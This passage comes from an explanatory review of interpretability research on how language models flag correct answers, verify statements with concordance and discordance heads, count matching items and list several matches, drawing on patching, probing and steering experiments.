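Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature. They first weakened the correct-answer features on option B, then repeated this while also adding such features to option A or option C. They changed only what the keys contained, and the model's answer shifted. This is more precise than planting a flag by replacing all of an item's activations, because the option keeps its other features. However, they steered every token from the start of an option's text to the start of the next option's text. That span includes the line break and the next letter, so the experiment doesn't show which token holds the mark.

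The correct-answer features seem to arise when features for the end of World War II, active in the question, combine with features for 1945 as the end of the war, active at the option. The researchers couldn't trace this step in detail because parts of the activations that their features don't describe obscured the connection between the tokens. They also analyzed only one multiple-choice question, which shows that the mechanism can occur in this model but not how often it does.

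### How a model might check an item

Another example from the same work suggests how a model could compute a flag. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude to answer yes or no to the statement that the colour of a banana is yellow. They found no clear evidence that the model worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with "yellow", as they had expected.

Instead, some attention heads compared the two words directly. What the researchers call concordance heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" and passed on a signal that the property was plausible, while discordance heads attended from "red" to "banana" and signaled that the statement was wrong. Later layers turned these signals into "Yes" or "No".

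The mathematics of the two kinds of head is almost opposite. A head's score for two tokens is h_q W_QK h_kᵀ, as before. Suppose that W_QK acts along only one direction, with strength λ, and that the two residual streams extend x and y along it. The score is then

score = λxy

If λ is 4, two tokens with x = y = 1 score 4 and a pair with x = 1 and y = −1 scores −4, so the head attends to tokens that agree with the current one. If λ is −4, the signs are reversed and the head attends to tokens that disagree. In the real heads, the eigenvalues of W_QK, which correspond to λ, were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads.

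Kamath and colleagues confirmed the effect by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads, without changing the text. The concordance heads attended less to the banana, the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" with concordance heads took stronger steering than turning a "Yes" into a "No" with discordance heads. They suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, and that the model answers "Yes" only when all the checks pass.

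The same heads also helped check sums. Given 18 + 5 = 23, the concordance heads at "23" attended to the 5 and matched it with features for numbers separated by intervals of 5. When the sum was 18 + 6 = 23, the discordance heads attended to the 6 instead.

In a question-first list, concordance heads could compare "Peach" with "fruit" and leave a flag at "Peach". The item would supply the query and the condition would supply the key, which is the reverse of their roles in a filter head. This is only a plausible extension of the banana example, because nobody has traced the flags in list prompts to concordance heads.

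### Can marks be the main mechanism?

Correct-answer features can't be a model's only way of answering multiple-choice questions, because models can also answer when the options come before the question. In that case, no mark on an option can depend on the question.

Some conditions make marks unreliable even when the question comes first. Suppose a user asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the first option is rock. Rock beats scissors but loses to paper, so the model can't mark it as right or wrong before reading the second option. The same problem arises with the last animal in a list, since another animal could follow any given one, though the model could still flag every animal and choose between them later. An important detail added after the options could also make an earlier mark wrong.

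These cases rule out marks as a complete explanation. There is also evidence from Llama 3 models against the idea that a model relies on marks whenever they are available. In three combinations of model and question type, covering models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, almost the same attention heads contributed most directly to the right letter whether the question or the options came first. The strongest heads were identical and ranked in the same order. Accuracy was usually a little lower with the options first. On easy science questions, for example, the 70-billion-parameter model got 98.6% right with the question first and 91.8% with the options first.

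If the model used marks in one layout and an entirely different method in the other, the two sets of heads would probably differ more. Their overlap therefore suggests that the model uses one main method for both layouts, which can't be marks.

But this evidence covers only the last part of the process, because the analysis ranks heads by their direct effect on the output and so leaves out heads that act through later heads. The most influential heads may be like the correct-letter heads that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla, which seem to receive the choice from elsewhere and supply its letter. Such heads could work the same way whether the choice came from flags or from filter heads. A head that reads marks in one layout could also match meanings in the other. The results come only from Llama 3 models, and they are consistent with marks being a backup or strengthening another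 method.

Models can use two routes, which resolves much of the disagreement. They have to match items after reading the question when it comes last, and they can still do so to some extent when it comes first. But in Llama-70B's question-first list prompts, replacing the items' activations halved the accuracy, and the model chose an item with a planted flag over the one that met the condition. Models therefore seem to rely mainly on marks in those prompts, despite the overlap between heads in multiple-choice questions.

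It is less clear whether the stored marks are also the main method for multiple-choice questions. The most direct test would be to run the neutral-text experiment on the Llama 3 multiple-choice prompts, but nobody has reported doing so. If accuracy dropped a lot with the question first and only a little with the options first, that would show that the model uses two different methods, even though the same heads are involved in both.

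### A truth value for a single number

A match flag is a stored answer to a yes-or-no test, separate from how the model later uses it. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for this kind of separation in a simpler task. Each prompt states a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", gives eight examples, and ends with a number for the model to classify.

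In normal prompts, "the number passed" and "the answer is dog" always go together, so these prompts can't show which of the two an activation contains. The researchers therefore added a swapped rule, under which numbers greater than 5 give "cat" and the others give "dog". With two rules and numbers that either pass or fail, there are four kinds of prompt.

Suppose the destination prompt has the normal rule and the number 8, so its answer is "dog". The other three prompts supply activations from the last token, one layer at a time. If a layer carries the truth value of the condition, the patched model should apply the normal rule to that value. If the layer carries the answer word, the model should give the source prompt's answer.

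| Source prompt | Its own answer | Patched answer if the layer carries the truth value | Patched answer if the layer carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule, number 3 | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Swapped rule, number 8 | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | Dog | Cat | Dog |

The two prompts with the swapped rule distinguish the possibilities. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, English prompts gave a sharp boundary between layers 22 and 23. At layers 20 to 22, patching from the swapped rule with a passing number never changed the answer, while patching with a failing number changed it in 97% to 100% of trials, so these layers carry the truth value. From layer 23, the passing number changed the answer in 99% of trials and the failing number in 0%, so the last token then carries the word.

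Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated this in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, with the rules in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. They decided beforehand to count a layer as carrying the truth value only if the failing number changed the answer in at least 60% of trials and the passing number changed it in at most 20%. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met this standard at the layer their procedure selected. In the exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, the failing number changed the answer in 57% of trials at the selected layer, but a slightly earlier layer met the standard.

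The truth value wasn't specific to "greater than 5" either. In Gemma-3-4B, a similar layer-by-layer patch worked for thresholds of 3 and 7, for membership in the set {2, 3, 5, 7}, and for beginning with a vowel.

The model seems to test the number at the number's own token before moving the result to the end. Patching at that token had the most effect at layers 14 and 15 of Gemma-3-4B, where it changed the answer in roughly 75% to 83% of trials, and had no effect by layer 20. In the flag route, the model likewise checks an item at its own token and uses the result later.

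However, these patches could have moved the number instead of the result of the test. To tell the two apart, researchers could take the activation for 6 from a prompt with the condition "greater than 7" and put it into a prompt with the condition "greater than 3". The model would then treat the condition as false if the patch carried the result, and as true if it carried the number. Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge that they didn't run this kind of experiment.

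They also looked for a general mechanism that turns the truth value into the right word. At the layer where the word first appears, they trained a patch along one to eight directions to switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". It worked on all held-out prompts with those words in all three models. But when the answers were "fox" and "owl", the same patch switched at most 1.3% of answers.

In Gemma-3-4B, the patch did transfer to Tamil and Chinese prompts that kept "dog" and "cat" as the answers, with success rates of 97% to 100%, so it depended on the answer words and not on the language of the rule. Training on two pairs of words didn't produce a general patch either. A patch trained on "dog" and "cat" together with "block" and "allow" still failed on "fox" and "owl", although it worked up to 46% of the time on "flag" and "approve", which are similar in meaning to "block" and "allow".

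Without the test on new words, the perfect score on "dog" and "cat" would have looked like evidence for a general routing mechanism. Makelov and colleagues and Sutter and colleagues warn that trained patches can mislead in this way. The search covered only a limited set of directions and layers, so a general mechanism could still exist in a form that the patch couldn't capture.

The resemblance to match flags is limited because each prompt asks the model to test one number, not a list. The model has only one result to store, and the rule supplies the two possible answers. With a list, the model has to store a result for each item, find the one that passed, and retrieve that item's name.

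## Prompts with several matches: counting, listing and stopping

When only the peach meets the condition, the model can answer once an attention head has copied the peach to the final token. If the bus and the scooter both meet it, the model has to turn two matches into one number to count the vehicles. This is hard for attention because averaging the matches' values loses how many there were. To list the vehicles, the model has to write "Bus", then "Scooter" rather than "Bus" again, and then stop.

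Filter heads explain only part of this, since Llama-70B could usually still count the matches without the filter heads for that task. Most other research on counting uses lists in which every item counts, so there is no condition to test and the answer is the length of the list. Those results may not hold for tasks such as counting only the vehicles in a mixed list.

### A running count inside the list

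Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, studied lists of one to nine fruits, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. They copied one item's activations into a short counting prompt with a placeholder item and looked at the number the model gave. When the list repeated "apple", the third apple's activations produced "3" and the seventh's produced "7". The model gave the expected number a probability of at least 84% at all nine positions.

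When every fruit in the list was different, the items were less informative, and the ninth item gave the expected number with a probability of only 12%. The commas were more reliable, and from the second on, each gave the number of the next item with a probability of at least 90%. Replacing the activations of every comma with those of the first reduced the model's performance by 75 percentage points for repeated fruit and 97 for different fruit.

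The model seems to take its answer from the final value of this running count. Setting the last item's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct number by an average of 95 percentage points, even though the question came after the list.

To test whether the count continues from item to item, the researchers replaced the first two items of one list with the last two items of another. With five items in the source list and six in the destination list, a counter that carries on would reach 5 + 6 − 2 = 9. They averaged the rise in the probability of 9 and the fall in the probability of the original answer. This average was 0.90 when the question came first but only 0.16 when it came last. Even with the question first, it was only 0.23 when they moved one item instead of two. The evidence for a continuing counter is therefore strong only in some prompts.

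Larger counts appear in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the counts from 1 to 9 became readable one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16. An argument in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* may explain this order. The result of a token's computation in one layer can reach later tokens only in the next layer or above, so a record that every item updates in turn would soon run out of layers.

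Large counts are also harder to tell apart. Bai and Mehrotra found in *Count Me If You Can* that, in two models with about 30 billion parameters, the representations of neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those of neighbouring small counts.

### Wrong answers despite a readable count

A model can represent the right count and still give the wrong answer. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items were inside a pair of brackets. They also trained probes to read the true count from the activations at the point where the model answers. The table shows results for 520 lists of common words.

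| Model | Right answers | Typical error | Wrong answers where the probe read the true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.7% | Weak tendency to miss odd lengths | 86.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4% | Nearby even number for an odd length | 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.5% | Nearby even number for an odd length | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | Number too low | 96.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 40.2% | Nearby even number for an odd length | 93.3% |
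| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | Nearby even number for an odd length | 90.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | One of a few mid-sized numbers | 95.3% |

Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7% of the time. The researchers also trained probes to predict the number the model gave. On the same wrong answers, these succeeded only 40% to 76% of the time, so the true count was easier to read than the model's wrong count.

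All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, although the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. This is evidence against the explanation that models lose track when items split into many tokens. The differences between models also count against it, as they do against any explanation that applies equally to all models.

The same error can have different causes in different models. The researchers multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, a change they had found by studying Qwen's mistakes on odd lengths. It corrected 20% of these mistakes in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma. In Qwen, it also broke more answers (182) than it fixed (84).

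Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traced a similar failure to one MLP in Llama-3.2-1B. When the prompt repeats "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, the model answers "8". A probe can recover the right count from the first layer onwards. But when Venkatesh converted the activations into vocabulary scores, the top-scoring number was 12 just before the MLP in layer 14 of 16 and 8 just after it. The same change occurred at every length tested from 8 to 15.

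Venkatesh's experiments support the claim that the MLP helps to produce the wrong answer, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that it overwrites a correct count. The number the MLP displaced was 12, not 10, and setting its output to zero never corrected a wrong answer. With ten apples the model still answered "8", and with 12 or 15 it answered "16". Separating the words with commas fixed the error in two of the three models that failed, so the format of the list matters too. These tests used one prompt per condition.

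### Counting only the matches

If every item in a list matches, a probe for the number of matches could succeed by reading the prompt's length, but when only some items match, the model needs a count that doesn't depend on length. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested for such a count in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using lists in which a target item appeared several times among other items. The directions for the number of targets and the length of the list in the models' activations were nearly perpendicular, so the models represent the two separately.

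When the six models answered directly, only 10% to 48% of their counts were correct, although they reliably counted longer lists in which every item was the same. In three of the models, a probe gave the exact number of targets more often than the model did. In the other three it didn't, so the models may have difficulty partly with counting the targets and not only with stating the count.

Hasani and colleagues' experiments suggest that counting is difficult partly because a model's running count can restart partway through a list. In the list apple, apple, orange, orange, orange, peach, peach, peach, peach, the last orange carries the count 3 and the last peach carries 4, as if each kind of fruit had its own counter. But in a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple carries 4, not 6. No item then holds the answer to "How many apples are there?", so the model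 has to add 2 and 4. If only one other item separates the two groups, the count usually continues.

Hasani and colleagues also compared questions about one kind of fruit with questions about the whole list. They used mixed lists of up to nine items, some of them repeated.

| Model | Position of the question | One kind of fruit | All the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | After the list | 88.1% | 92.0% |
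| Qwen2.5 | Before the list | 88.3% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3 | After the list | 94.4% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3 | Before the list | 89.9% | 1.4% |

A condition therefore doesn't always make counting harder, although the questions about one kind have an advantage here because their answers are smaller. The study also found that models tend to answer with the largest running count anywhere in the list. With a separate counter for each fruit, that count would be the size of one group rather than the total, which would fit Llama 3's failure on totals. The researchers didn't check whether this explains the errors.

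A model can recognize another apple just by matching the word, but it needs the words' meanings to recognize that a train and a car are both vehicles, as in Sen Sharma and colleagues' count task. None of these experiments traces how a model gets from a category to a count.

A single non-matching item can also cause errors. Venkatesh replaced one of the ten apples with "banana" and asked for the number of apples. With spaces between the words, none of the five models gave the right answer, 9. Qwen2.5-3B, which counts ten apples correctly, answered "10", the length of the list, even though the final token put two to four times as much attention on the banana as on the average apple in 10 of the model's 36 layers.

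### What written reasoning changes

The methods described so far must all finish within one pass through the layers. If the model writes something down first, each written token is fed back in at the first layer, and later computations can build on it. In Ait Hou and colleagues' study, asking models to list the items before giving the number almost eliminated errors in the three models tested. Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B reached about 98% to 100% accuracy, and OLMo reached 100% on even lengths and 97% on odd ones.

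In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model when it is asked to count records in a long text. They scattered up to 20 records, each giving a city's score, through passages such as essays. They compared 12 pairs of models or settings, where one of each pair answers directly and the other reasons in writing first. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% with 3 records, 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. Averaged over all lengths and counts, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

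When Qwen3-8B answers directly, some heads at the final token spread their attention over most of the records. Disabling 32 of these heads changed the count by 54.5% of the true number on average, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. The model uses the information these heads gather, but that information is imprecise. With ten records in the passage, a classifier correctly identified a record's position in the sequence from its activations only 46% of the time.

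When the model reasons, it writes out the records one by one, and certain heads attend mostly to the record it will write next. In one example, about 90% of the attention that a single head gave to the ten records went to the next one. In 98% of cases, the same kind of classifier could identify how far the model had got in writing the list.

The researchers then tested whether this record of progress guides the model. They used unnumbered lists so that the model couldn't read its position from the last number. After the model had written the fifth item, for example, they replaced that item's activations with those from the sixth. If the record guides the model, it should then skip the sixth item and write the seventh. It did so in 24 of 30 trials in Qwen3-8B and 21 of 30 in Gemma-4-E4B, and then usually continued correctly from there. Replacing the activations with the model's own gave this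 result in 0 and 2 trials, respectively.

Once the list is complete, the model no longer needs the passage. Setting the activations of the original records to zero left Qwen's accuracy at 97%, while doing the same to the written list reduced it to 1%. Reasoning therefore lets the model find the matching records one at a time and then count them in a short list, which avoids the difficult search for all of them at once.

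This also helps when only some records match. In another test, each passage had ten records, some about cities and the rest about flowers, and the model had to count one kind. Reasoning raised accuracy from 32% to 96% in Qwen and from 30% to 62% in Gemma. Disabling the heads that find the next record reduced Qwen's success at writing it to 16.5%, compared with 91.3% when random heads were disabled. But the researchers chose these heads based on the record the model wrote next, whether or not it matched. So the heads might skip the flowers when the question is about cities, or the model might write down both kinds and sort them afterwards.

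Reasoning has limits of its own. If each search fails independently with probability γ, the chance of finding all N records is

(1 − γ)^N

If the model has a 5% chance (γ) of missing each record, independently of the others, it finds all of 5 records 77% of the time but all of 20 only 36% of the time. Failures seem to be more common in longer passages, where accuracy with many records falls even when the model uses reasoning.

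Written notes also work only when the items can be told apart. A model can write "Paris, done" and look for the next city, but in a list of identical items it can't tell which item a note refers to. Dai and Fan measured how many identical items 205 models could count before they were wrong more often than right. The median limit was 50 and the highest was 627. Across 77 models tested both with and without reasoning, the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

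Dividing the list into groups can make the notes useful again. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) put vertical bars between short groups of identical items and asked models to write each group's count before the total. The table shows accuracy on lists of 21 to 30 items for Qwen2.5-7B and 91 to 100 items for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

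| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 13% | 24% | 20% |
| Written steps only | 11% | 26% | 60% |
| Bars only | 13% | 11% | 79% |
| Bars and written steps | 61% | 86% | 91% |

Qwen and GPT-4o needed both changes, while either one alone helped Gemini. In Qwen, the running count restarts at each bar, so it stays small enough to be reliable. Heads in layers 19 to 23 carry the count from the end of each group to the written step, and the same layers later collect the written counts for the total. Without written steps, models often failed to add the groups together. For lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers equalled the size of the largest group, as expected if the model answers with its largest running count.

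### Choosing the next panel in a picture

To list the matches, the model has to keep track of which ones it has named. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* traces this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images as well as text. Each image is a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape. The model has to name the letter inside one shape, such as a star, or the letters inside every copy of a shape, such as all the hearts.

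At the word for the shape, 16 attention heads in layers 15 to 21 of 36 find the matching panels. The researchers call them binding heads. To see how they work, the researchers patched the eight heads with the strongest effect on each part of the comparison, most of them binding heads. Suppose the source question asks about a heart and the destination question about a star:

- **Patching the queries moves the request.** The model gave the letter inside the destination image's heart in 81.0% of trials.
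- **Patching the image keys moves the layout.** The model looked for the star where the source image had it, and gave the letter in that panel of the destination image, in 83.1% of trials.

Filter heads divide the work between queries and keys in a similar way. But binding heads pass on the panel's location, not the letter it contains. Copying values from the source image instead left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of trials. Another group, the relay heads, carries the location to the token where the model answers.

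After each letter in a list, the model has to track how far it has got. It could store this as a count ("two done"), a set ("panels 2 and 4 done") or a position ("done up to panel 4"). To distinguish these, the researchers used a pair of prompts for which each possibility predicts a different answer. In the source prompt, the model had already written the letters from panels 2 and 4. They copied the activations at the comma after the second letter into a destination prompt with nothing written yet and hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6.

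| What the comma carries | Panel whose letter comes next |
|---|---|
| A count of two | 3 |
| The set of panels 2 and 4 | 1 |
| A position, panel 4 | 6 |

At layer 20, the model gave the letter from panel 6 in 98.4% of trials, so the comma carries a position, which the researchers call a cursor. In at most 1.2% of trials, the model gave the answer expected if the comma carried a set. At layers 13 to 18, it usually gave the letter from panel 3, so the comma carries a count before it carries the cursor.

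The model recomputes the cursor from the answer it has written so far, rather than passing it from one letter to the next, so it doesn't run out of layers. The binding heads match the last written letter to its panel. When the researchers made these heads read an image in which that letter was one panel further right, the model skipped a heart in 84.2% of trials. When they stopped the comma from attending to the last letter, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8% of trials.

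To learn how the model picks the next panel, the researchers began its answer with letters in an unusual order. When the answer began with only the second heart's letter, the model wrote the third heart's letter next in 92.8% of lists and the first heart's in only 2.6%. When it began with the third heart's letter and then the first's, the model wrote the second's next in 95.6%. The model therefore tends to pick the nearest unwritten match to the right of the cursor.

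The model must also be using its written answers to rule out panels that the cursor alone would allow. When the answer already gives the second heart's letter and then the first's, the next heart to the right of the first is the second again. The model skipped that heart and chose the third in 87.2% of lists. When the researchers hid the second heart's letter from the last comma, the model wrote that letter again in 52.8% of lists.

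The model ends the list when no matches are left to write. This choice happens at the last letter written, where the model can write either a comma or a token that ends the answer. By patching a small group of heads there, the researchers made finished lists continue in 100% of trials and unfinished lists stop in 96.8%. They found no similarly small group for choosing the next panel, which seems to involve many components in layers 20 to 25.

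After the model selects a panel, 32 gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 read the letter in it. In the single-answer task, patching in these heads' queries from a source prompt made the model read that prompt's panel in 74.0% of trials, while patching random heads had no effect. When the model was writing a list, pointing the gaze heads at a panel not yet listed moved the answer to that panel in 88.2% of trials, but pointing them at one already listed worked in only 0.6%.

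Part of the mechanism also appears when the model describes ordinary photographs. When the researchers blocked attention from the comma to the object just described, the model named that object again in 79.6% of cases. The more precise tests, including the one that distinguishes between a count, a set and a position, used the strips of panels.

### Naming several matches in text

A text model could avoid repeating itself by suppressing answers it has already given, without using a cursor. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found such a process in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked the models to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. For the United States, the answers might be Los Angeles, San Francisco and Seattle.

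At every step, the MLPs in the middle and later layers raise the scores of all three cities, including any already written. From about layer 28 of 32, attention heads attend to the written cities and lower their scores, and the MLPs strengthen this effect. Seattle can then get the highest score even though the model has also recalled the other two cities. Adding noise to the written answers and then restoring individual activations changed the probability of the next answer by up to about 55 percentage points, so the next answer depends on those already written.

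This differs from the picture task, where the model chooses a panel before it reads the letter. But the answers here come from the model's memory, not from a list in the prompt. The study also included only runs with three correct answers, so it doesn't show what goes wrong when a model repeats itself or how a model determines that a list is complete.

Suppression can also act on items in the prompt. Yan and Jia cite work on GPT-2 by Merullo and colleagues, in which some heads stop later heads from copying repeated items from a list in the text. In a filter task, filter heads could attend to both the bus and the scooter, and suppression could stop the model from repeating the bus after writing it. This is a hypothesis, because neither study included a task in which a model had to name every item that meets a condition.

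Shan and colleagues provide the closest evidence from text for a cursor. Their transplanted activations made the model skip a record in its written list. But those activations contained the record's content as well as its number, so the model could have continued from a count of six finished records, from the sixth record's place in the passage, or by finding that record again and moving to the next one.

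The tests that identified the cursor, the preference for the nearest unwritten match and the decision to stop used images, so they don't establish that a language model lists the vehicles in a text prompt the same way. It is plausible, because text models have position codes that could serve as a cursor. The panel test would be easy to adapt to text. In the source prompt, the answer so far would include the vehicles in places 2 and 4, and the destination list would have vehicles in places 1, 2, 3 and 6. After a transplant at the comma, the model would name the vehicle in place 3 if it tracks a count, place 1 if it tracks a set and place 6 if it tracks a position.
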